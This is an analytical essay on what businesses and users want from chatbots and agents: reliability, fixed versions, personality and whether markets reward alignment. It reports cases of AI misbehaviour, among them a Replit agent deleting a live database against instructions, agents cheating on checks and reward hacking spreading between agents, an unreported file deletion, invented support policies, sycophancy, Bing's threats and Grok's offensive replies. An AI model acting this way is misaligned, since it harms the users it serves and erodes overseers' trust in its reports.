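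The chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, was too obedient. In December 2023 a visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered a dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer did not sell him the car, so the direct harm was embarrassment and the loss of the chatbot, which soon disappeared from the site. Bakke could predict the chatbot's behaviour well because it followed his instructions. It was aligned with the user's immediate wishes, against the interests of the company that had deployed it.

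A similar promise from a system authorised to complete sales could cost more. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it is still unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it.

In April 2025 Cursor, a programming tool, lost some customers after its support chatbot invented a policy. Users had found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device. Before the company could correct the mistake, several people wrote on Reddit and Hacker News that they had cancelled. A co-founder apologised, refunded the user and said that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails. The company did not say how many people had left, but it kept growing, and by June it reported more than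 $500 million in annualised revenue.

These four cases became famous because they were funny or alarming, so they are a poor guide to the usual harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from websites that programmers use. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, 38% caused losses the user could recover, 17% were hard to fix and 3% caused severe or irreversible harm. A language model assigned these ratings, and nobody verified the reports. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than a harmless oddity, so severe incidents are probably rarer in ordinary use than in this collection.

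### Fixed versions and repeatable answers

Developers who build a product on a model often want to keep using the same version. AI companies let them do this by offering dated copies of their models, called snapshots. A developer can test a snapshot thoroughly, build a product around it and test the next one before switching.

A change in style that a person would barely notice can break software. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on programming problems. The share of answers that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. The update could have caused an outage at a company that fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program, even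 though a user chatting with the model might have considered it an improvement.

Structured outputs address this problem. The developer supplies a template, for example one that requires a customer's name, an order number and a refund amount in dollars. Before the model chooses each token, software rules out any that would break the template. If the refund amount must be a number, the model cannot write "I'm so sorry to hear that" in its place. This guarantees the format of the answer, but the model can still enter the wrong amount.

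Exactly repeatable answers are harder to provide. As the Thinking Machines test showed, answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because chips add rounded numbers in an order that depends on how busy the server is. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of these sums for each token, so rounding can still occasionally change a word. The model then generates every later token from the changed text.

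A model that always gives the same answer to the same message is less useful to many businesses than it sounds. It helps an engineer reproduce a fault or an auditor check a decision, but customers seldom phrase a question in exactly the same words. The model may still give contradictory answers to "Can I return this?" and "Is it too late to send this back?" A company that needs consistent answers has to test many wordings or have the model pass on a reply that a person has approved.

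Businesses also ask for notice before a company retires a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for its publicly released models, while ChatGPT's individual users had about two weeks to prepare for the loss of GPT-4o. Businesses probably get more notice because they may have to repeat months of testing. But most do not want to keep one model for ever. Dataiku advises them to design systems that can switch between models easily, and warns that migrations will otherwise be expensive. It sells tools for this, but the advice makes sense when newer models are often better and cheaper. Businesses mostly want control over when a change happens, as did many of GPT-4o's defenders.

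### Why agents need more reliability

An agent can fail at any one of the many steps in its task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a failure at any step ruins the task, and failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

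| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

Someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time would hardly notice the difference between these two models, but a business that runs 50-step tasks would see one fail eight times as often as the other.

How much that business would pay for the better model depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the less reliable agent costs $1 per task and the more reliable one $3. If an employee has to spend $20 worth of time on each failed task, the average cost is about $8.90 with the cheap agent and $4 with the expensive one. If a failure costs only $2 to fix, the averages are about $1.80 and $3.10. The two agents cost the same when a failure costs a little under $6. Customers who care only about cost may therefore still choose the more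 reliable agent, and a marketing firm drafting slogans may reasonably choose differently from a payroll department.

The formula underestimates the reliability of agents that notice and correct their own mistakes. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. A company can often add such checks itself, so it may buy an ordinary model and spend the savings on testing the model's work.

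Failures also tend to cluster, which can help or hurt. Suppose an agent does ten equally common kinds of task, and it never fails at nine of them but fails at 10% of the steps in the tenth. Its average reliability per step is 99%, yet it completes about 90% of all 50-step tasks, compared with 61% if every step had a 1% chance of failure. A buyer who knows which kind of task the agent fails at can give that work to a person. This gives businesses a good reason to value predictable failure, even when two agents have the same average reliability.

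Failures can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automatic check). When an agent saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A business that runs hundreds of agents could therefore go a long time with few failures and then have many at once, and catching the first cheat would not necessarily stop the rest.

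The formula also counts every failure as equally bad. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a coding service, when its agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent told him he could not recover the data. He tried anyway and got it back, so he lost only time and confidence in the product. Replit apologised and began keeping test databases separate from live ones, which limits the harm from a failure without making the agent more reliable.

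### Cheating and whether buyers respond

Cheating is a particular problem for businesses because the work looks finished. UK AISI, a government institute, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often different models cheat. It runs each model through 25 scenarios several times and counts the runs in which the agent tampers with the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

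| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. These rates are unsuitable for the multi-step task formula because they describe chosen scenarios, not an average working day. They also don't measure safety in general. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in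 which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Gray Swan published its results on 1 December, so they cannot yet have had much effect on sales, but buyers may have noticed cheating for themselves. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. These shares are consistent with buyers rewarding honest work or simply buying the most capable models, and PitchBook's estimate predates most of the models in the table.

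Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that business customers may react to quality. Its revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which explains less than half of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) attributes the slowdown partly to a run of Claude models that people disliked, including Opus 5, and to a strong competing model from OpenAI.

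Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor in Gray Swan's test, so cheating may have been one of the things people disliked. But Mowshowitz does not say so, and he also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps customers' data and a possible seasonal dip. Testing whether buyers punish cheating would require comparing models with similar prices and abilities but different cheating rates. Many customers would also have to notice the cheating before it could affect what they buy, and successful cheating is hard to detect.

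### Refusals and brand voice

Businesses that want a predictable model don't necessarily want a cautious one, and they complain when a model refuses legitimate work. A moderation team needs a model to read abusive messages, and a security firm may want it to write an attack to test a client's defences. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused unnecessarily, and advertised fewer refusals as an improvement. There are few good figures on how many business customers this affected, but Anthropic would be unlikely to have advertised the change if its customers wanted the most restrictive model available.

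Refusals do more harm in long tasks, because a single one can stop the whole task. If an agent needlessly refuses one step in 200, about 22% of its 50-step tasks will stop before they are finished. Developers can plan around a fixed, well-documented limit, so businesses can want both fewer constraints and more predictability.

Some businesses also want a distinctive personality for their own products. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, used OpenAI's technology to let paying customers practise by video call with Lily, a sarcastic cartoon teenager. A general assistant's polite, even manner would spoil the character, but Duolingo also needs Lily to stay in character from one lesson to the next and avoid saying anything that would upset a parent. Customers may be paying mainly for speaking practice, so the feature is weak evidence of demand for sarcasm, but it does show that a cautious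 corporate buyer can also want personality.

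## How companies have adjusted their chatbots' personalities

Unlike Duolingo, which had to find a suitable manner for one cartoon character, a company that runs a general assistant has to choose a default for everyone who never opens the settings. Its choices are useful evidence because it can see who came back, who cancelled and how people behaved in its tests. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spent on each answer because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In September it loosened the default permission for new health-data connections, noting that more than 70% of users already chose to let ChatGPT use such data without asking each time.

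OpenAI rarely publishes the figures behind a change in its chatbot's tone. A company may also change its chatbot to satisfy regulators, investors or its own staff.

### ChatGPT's manner after GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it offered four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Eight days later it made the default personality warmer because users had found GPT-5 "too reserved and professional". The change added small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances.

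OpenAI said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. It had good reason to check, since Altman had called an updated GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" that April, as Fortune reported. But in this announcement OpenAI counted only excessive flattery as sycophancy, and a model could avoid flattery and still side with a user who was wrong. Some users still complained of sycophancy, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five attempts to get ChatGPT to flatter and agree, and reaches a different conclusion.

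The next model, GPT-5.1, arrived on 12 November. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), described its most-used version as warmer and cited user feedback. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had "openly rebelled" over earlier changes to ChatGPT's personality. Some users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an investigation of the model's verbal habits. GPT-5.2 followed in December with a more professional manner, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that other users disliked its tone.

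OpenAI also expanded the settings to eight styles, including the default, with GPT-5.1, and on 19 December it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each control, sometimes called a slider, has only three positions (more, default and less), as a disappointed writer pointed out in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*.

Even with all these options available, OpenAI kept adjusting the default. The table lists the main changes to its manner from OpenAI's release notes.

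| Date | Model | Change to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with small acknowledgements |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer caveats and "overly declarative" phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
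| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | More direct, with fewer needless questions and emoji |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | More natural, with fewer long or bulleted answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Less formulaic formatting |

OpenAI made these nine changes in a little over ten months, about one every five or six weeks. The first three made ChatGPT friendlier or more conversational, while most of the later ones removed habits that had become irritating. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that people like a moderately friendly chatbot best. It also suggests that OpenAI did not expect people to fix an annoying default themselves. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can provoke a backlash.

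Some changes in manner came without an announcement or official explanation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes an August 2026 chat about a television series in which ChatGPT called a character's actions "f**** awful". The journalist had said nothing stronger than "God damn". Colleagues had noticed similar swearing, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's main models two weeks earlier, but its release notes do not mention swearing. A few reports can't show how common the swearing was or how many people minded.

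In September, some users complained that ChatGPT began almost every response with their name. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 24 November that a new model tuned for conversation had arrived, and users soon had the opposite complaint. One said ChatGPT knew their name but had not used it in six conversations. Another got generic pet names instead of a preferred nickname. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 8 December that OpenAI was rolling out a fix. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI said the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less often and had "overcorrected".

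Bleuel's explanation suggests that OpenAI reused an instruction from one model in the next. An instruction that restrains a strong habit in one model may completely suppress a milder form of it in another. If so, keeping a personality stable across versions requires adjusting the instructions each time. The episode is weaker evidence about user demand. OpenAI responded within about two weeks to complaints that journalists had traced to a handful of posts, either because its own data showed a wider problem or because the fix was easy.

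### What other companies chose

Anthropic mostly relies on one trained character for Claude. Its constitution for the model compares Claude to an actor, who can take on different voices while keeping the same underlying values and personality. A business can therefore ask for a terse Claude or a playful one, but Anthropic wants both to be equally honest.

Microsoft, which had once limited Bing's conversations to five turns, began promoting personality again in October 2025. It gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated face called Mico and a conversation style called Real Talk, which is meant to challenge the user's assumptions. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, ruled out erotic chatbots.

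Elon Musk's xAI has gone furthest in marketing a provocative chatbot, Grok. It has offered voice modes with names such as "Unhinged", and TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok's "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. Spicy mode generates sexualised images and videos, so its appeal comes more from weaker constraints than from personality.

Grok also shows how hard it is to control how provocative a chatbot is. In July 2025 xAI added instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Grok then praised Hitler in public replies on X, and xAI apologised and removed the instructions. People later used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes.

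In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

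OpenAI's cancellation of adult mode is poor evidence that demand was weak, since the company presumably expected people to use the feature when it announced it. OpenAI was also closing its Sora video app that week to concentrate on other products. A company can believe that many customers want something and still decide that the resulting scandals, lawsuits and unhappy employees would cost more than those customers would pay.

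All four companies offer more than a plain, neutral assistant, which suggests they think personality helps sell chatbots. But they watch and copy one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

### How companies train a character

Companies can give a chatbot a personality quickly and cheaply with written instructions, but the effect may fade, as it did in the longer conversations that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested. Character training changes the model itself, so it behaves in character without instructions.

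The process starts with a written description of the character, often in the first person, which might include the line "I tell people when I think they are wrong, but I do it kindly." The model then writes messages that would bring out this trait, such as one from a user who is sure that a weak business plan cannot fail. It writes several replies to each message, with the description in view.

In the method Anthropic described in 2024, Claude next ranked its own replies by how well they fitted the description. A kind but candid reply would rank above both a harsh one and one that only praised the plan. Anthropic then used preference training on these rankings so that Claude would favour the higher-ranked kind of reply even without the description. No human had to rate the replies, but researchers still wrote the traits and checked how each one affected the model's behaviour.

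Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of such a method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They added "introspective" examples, in which the model writes about its own character, and trained three open models to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones.

A model's description of itself as humorous may not match its behavior, so Maiya and colleagues measured the models' revealed preferences, meaning which traits they chose to express when they could pick. Training produced clear changes across many traits at once. It also shaped the personas more effectively than written instructions or steering vectors, the method Kirk and colleagues used to adjust friendliness. The trained personas held up better against user messages meant to break them.

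This is good evidence that a developer can make a distinctive personality fairly predictable, but the test covered small sets of personas and models and did not follow real users through months of conversation. The malevolent persona also shows that a stable character can be a harmful one. Character training aligns a model with whatever the developer wrote down, which may not be what users or society would want.

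OpenAI had another difficulty with its Nerd preset, later called Nerdy. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After that model's launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI eventually found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which means that Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

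The cause was a reward that OpenAI designed to make the Nerdy style more playful. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's own answers then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the pattern.

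OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy style but mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its programming tool, Codex. Goblins are harmless, but the same process could spread a more serious trait, such as excessive agreement, from a preset that a few people enjoy to users who never chose it.

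### Whether settings resolve the conflict

In December 2025, ChatGPT users could choose from eight styles and adjust four controls with three positions each, which gives 648 combinations (8 × 3⁴), not counting the instructions they could write themselves. Offering users this choice might seem to free a company from deciding between personality and plainness.

Few people seem to use the alternative personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses, which may differ from its share of users, and OpenAI has not published figures for the other styles. If all seven alternatives had been as popular as Nerdy, they would have produced 17.5% of responses, and the default more than 80%. Most Bing users also kept the default tone, and few people in the Elon University poll had chosen personality traits for their chatbot.

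People may keep a chatbot's default personality because they like it, have never found the settings or don't know what they would prefer. A company could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning new users different defaults. If 80% of people kept a warm default and 80% kept a plain one, inertia would explain much of the result. If far more people switched away from the plain one, that would be evidence that users prefer warmth. OpenAI has enough new users to run this test in a day, but it has not published results from one.

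Changing a chatbot's tone can also change the information it gives. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the controls as a way to "adjust the vibe" while keeping the same capabilities, and illustrates them with tips for a job interview. The less warm example advises the user to research the company and confirm the logistics. The warmer one begins "You've got this" and leaves out both tips. These are short illustrations, not test results, but they show how encouragement can replace information, and a user who asks for more warmth may not realise that anything is missing.

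A personality setting also can't stop OpenAI from replacing the model underneath it. OpenAI generally keeps an old model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor. GPT-5.1 lasted four months, from November 2025 to March 2026. Anyone who had carefully adjusted its manner then had to start again with a different model. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, it moved its users to the default. It also plans to retire custom GPTs, the chatbots that users build with their own instructions, and to let people move them to a different kind of tool.

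What a setting does can change even when its name stays the same. When OpenAI shortened its model's thinking time in January 2026, it accidentally did the same to the "Extended" setting, which people had chosen because they wanted longer thinking. It restored the setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users between its faster and slower models in December 2025, and did the same for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. This made it easier to predict which model would answer, but OpenAI still decides when ChatGPT switches models for safety reasons.

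Teenagers have even less choice. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that in August 2026 OpenAI began trying to enrol all young users automatically in a stricter version, which is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, considers this an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and leaves adults with the riskier version because it is profitable. That does not follow from the age limit alone, since companies often allow adults things they withhold from children. But the stricter version does show that OpenAI can remove a trait that encourages attachment.

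Most people keep the default personality, so any change to it affects many users at once. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 want a reserved chatbot, 40 a moderately friendly one and 30 a very warm one. If the company moves its default from reserved to moderately friendly, 70 people get something closer to what they want, but the 30 who were content before now have a reason to complain. If the company later makes the chatbot very warm, the 40 who wanted moderate friendliness will also have a reason to complain. For a chatbot with more than a billion users, a change that upsets 1% of them upsets more than ten million people.

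The complaints about names fit this pattern. The people who disliked hearing their name in every reply in September were not necessarily the ones who missed it in November, and no single frequency would suit both groups. None of the four controls covers names, although users can ask ChatGPT to use theirs. A company could avoid some of these protests by changing the default only for new users. It would then have to reproduce the old personality on each new model for existing users, and OpenAI's trouble with names suggests that reusing the old instructions would not be enough.

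## What the demand implies for the commercial incentive to align models

Companies keep adjusting their chatbots' manner because customers notice it. It is less clear whether customers also reward a company for making the model do what it should. An optimistic argument from early 2023 is that people want systems that work as intended, so the market will pay companies to build them. This argument is strongest for failures that customers can see and that hurt the customers themselves.

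### The argument that safety sells

Belfield's *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), a Vox article published shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, argues from four premises that even a company that cares only about profit should invest heavily in safety. First, customers want a system that works as intended. Second, if a system behaves badly enough, its maker has to withdraw or restrict it, and a withdrawn product earns nothing. Third, safety work before release makes that outcome less likely. Fourth, safety work gives the company a good reputation, which helps it sell later products.

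Belfield supports the argument with examples. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after its release because it made racist statements. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it invented academic papers. ChatGPT stayed online and grew to more than 100 million users. Belfield thinks that, apart from its interface and word of mouth, ChatGPT did better than its rivals mainly because of its safety.

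These examples show that a company may have to withdraw a product after a bad enough failure. They are weaker evidence about sales, because Tay and Galactica were experiments with no paying customers. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI did not have to withdraw it. The company with the worst product in a group may therefore suffer commercially, but the company with the best one may not benefit from each further improvement.

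Belfield also cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that after six months of safety work, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI disallows and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Almost every customer wants factual answers, but someone who asks for disallowed content wants the model to comply, and voters on Chatbot Arena penalise refusals heavily. The first premise therefore fits the improvement in factual answers much better than the drop in responses to disallowed requests. GPT-4 was also better at reasoning and coding, so its commercial success doesn't show how much customers valued either safety improvement.

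In a later version of the argument, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Canadian members of parliament that people don't adopt AI more widely mainly because they "simply don't trust" it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He recommended building tools for specific purposes and testing that they work reliably for those purposes. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, but distrust may limit what they use it for. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may refuse to let it file a tax return.

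Aschenbrenner's argument in *Want to win the AGI race?*, a March 2023 post, relies less on customers. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He argues that society would not let a company deploy a system that many experts thought had, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Governments, journalists, employees and the company's own board would all oppose it. To sell AGI, a company would therefore need an alignment method convincing enough to produce a consensus that the system was safe.

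Aschenbrenner expects this response to be clumsy but thinks it could still be strict. He compares it to the reaction to Covid-19, when the United States went from apparent indifference to lockdowns within weeks. Even a 50% chance that society would block an unaligned system would make alignment very valuable commercially. A comment on *Want to win the AGI race?* describes safety work in this situation as a complement to capabilities work, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

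Nothing this strict has happened so far. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, two models from large companies cheated in more than half of their runs, and both companies had released them anyway. This shows that a company can sell a model with serious, measurable faults, though it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who was writing about systems more capable than people. His argument also implies, as he acknowledges in a footnote, that companies might keep alignment methods secret from one another if those methods became a competitive advantage.

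### Appearing to do what users want

Critics of both essays replied that customers reward a system that appears to do what they want. Suppose two chatbots summarise a 60-page contract, and one leaves out a penalty clause. A customer who has not read the contract sees two clear summaries and may prefer the shorter one. The company that made the chatbot that included the clause gains nothing unless the customer later discovers the omission and remembers which chatbot made it.

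The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a similar criticism of the methods OpenAI and Anthropic used at the time, which trained models to produce answers that a rater judged helpful, harmless and honest. The essay compares this training to the focus groups companies have long used to design products, and argues that it creates a chatbot that "sounds good" instead of one that is good. Under some of Anthropic's principles, the better response was the one that "indicates" or "implies" that the AI has good aims, so a model could satisfy them by describing itself favorably.

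An essay in The Gradient gives the example of asking ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both called her Mei and made her shy and studious, with parents who expected high achievement. Neither used an offensive word, but both relied on the same stereotype. One question to each chatbot can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how training can remove an obvious fault and leave a related one that fewer people would complain about.

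The criticism can be overstated. Training a chatbot not to insult people does make it insult fewer of them, and according to the essay, these methods may still reduce concrete harms. Appearance also tends to match substance when customers can easily check the result, as programmers can by running a piece of code.

Satisfying customers and aligning a model become different goals when checking the model's work is slow, expensive or impossible, which happens more often as models become more capable. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Critics of relying on the market were especially worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would pursue other aims later. Customers would have no complaint about such a model until it was too late. The critics concluded that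 people who care about these hidden problems should work on them rather than leave them to the market, since companies already have a reason to work on the visible ones.

Aschenbrenner's version of the argument partly answers this criticism, because governments and independent experts could test for faults that customers never see. But it depends on such tests existing, and on officials listening to the right experts and having the legal power to act on the results.

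### Whether Sydney cost Microsoft anything

Bing's chatbot weakens the premise that customers want what the developer intends. Microsoft regarded the Sydney persona's threats and declarations of love as a failure, but some testers wanted more of them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later recalled that a "Save Sydney" group had appeared on Reddit as soon as the company restrained the chatbot. Gizmodo reported that he said Sydney might come back someday. In a February 2023 online discussion of the chatbot's hostile replies, one participant wrote that the examples made Bing sound fun and that they had joined the waiting list as a result.

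Others in the discussion disagreed about whether the hostility harmed Microsoft. One argued that threatening customers must be the worst thing a chatbot could do for the company. Another thought a believable falsehood would be worse, because somebody might act on it, lose money and sue, while hostile language looked bad but had no obvious effect on profits. A third replied that publicity matters a great deal to profits when a product is new.

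The available figures show no loss from the Bing chatbot's hostility. Bing kept growing in the following weeks, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* credited the new chatbot with more of that growth than Microsoft did. A factual error apparently did more damage to a competitor. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023 after its Bard chatbot made the error in an advertisement. But investors may have been reacting more to the threat from Bing than to the error, and the fall in the share price doesn't show that Google lost customers. When a customer sued Air Canada over its chatbot's false answer, the airline had to pay only a trivial sum.

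Microsoft restrained the chatbot anyway, three days after Kevin Roose's conversation with it. Microsoft said it was limiting the length of conversations because long ones could confuse the model. That doesn't explain why it also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, which the chatbot could do in reply to a single question. Many of the most embarrassing quotations had come from discussions of its feelings and its rules, so the ban suggests that publicity influenced the decision.

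Lost sales are a less likely motive, because testers paid nothing and there was a waiting list to join them. But Microsoft had a great deal of business revenue to protect. In March 2023, a month after the caps, it announced an AI assistant for its Office programs, and a related chatbot that threatened people might have alarmed companies deciding whether to let that assistant read their email. Shorter conversations also cost less to run. Some staff presumably thought that a chatbot should not threaten people, whatever the effect on profits. Microsoft has not published enough about the decision to show which of these motives mattered most.

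The same motives had not been strong enough to delay the launch. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training. Microsoft was also trying to embarrass Google, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". One participant in the online discussion had assumed that a company selling mainly to businesses would release only reliable products, but no longer knew what to expect.

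Microsoft may also have had little warning from users. Mikhail Parakhin wrote on Twitter that earlier versions had run in India and Indonesia for a year without any complaints of this type, but the forum post from India in November 2022, if authentic, was one. Microsoft said after the launch that its internal tests would not typically have included such long conversations, and that it was testing in public to find unusual uses. The desire to beat a competitor therefore influenced the company before the release, while the incentive to restrain the chatbot became strong only after its failures made the front page.

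### Whose wishes bring in revenue

A company usually has a strong commercial reason to make a model follow the developer's intentions, because it cannot sell a model that ignores instructions as a tutor, a sales assistant or any other specific product. However, the need for revenue also influences what the developer intends. For example, a company could train a companion app to discourage people from saying goodbye, and an app that did this well would be aligned with its developer. The Gradient adds that companies selling general-purpose models have a reason to set as few limits of their own as possible, so that more customers can adapt the models to their needs.

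Companies also have a financial incentive to give users what they want in the moment, because ratings and visits measure this directly. The incentive is weaker when what users want is expensive to provide, such as hours of conversation on a flat subscription.

What the user would want on reflection matters commercially only if reflection changes what the user buys. It can do so when the consequences come quickly and are clearly the result of what the chatbot did. If a chatbot's formula produces the wrong total in a spreadsheet, the user may find the error that afternoon and switch to another service. But someone who follows a chatbot's advice to end a friendship may never learn whether the friend would have apologised, and even if they regret it a year later, they may blame the friend or themselves rather than the chatbot.

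Businesses can sometimes choose the assistant that users would choose for themselves on reflection. A company that buys an assistant for its staff can compare their work before and after, which an individual rarely does. But the company judges the assistant by its own interests. An employer might be pleased that an assistant makes people work faster even if they are forgetting how to do the work themselves.

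Revenue gives companies the least reason to consider the rest of society, since people outside a transaction pay nothing and so have no business to withdraw. Companies can even earn money by helping customers harm them. A customer may pay for fake reviews, for example, or for sexualised images of a classmate. Companies still have some commercial reasons to protect outsiders, since harming them can bring bad publicity and might lead employees to leave or put off business customers who don't want to be associated with a scandal. These reasons all depend on somebody discovering the harm and tracing it to the company.

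Sycophancy is a useful test because these wishes conflict within a single reply. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may at first enjoy hearing that the sister was wrong. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that such replies also make users more eager to return, which may help the developer's revenue. But the user might regret the reply on reflection, and the sister may get no apology.

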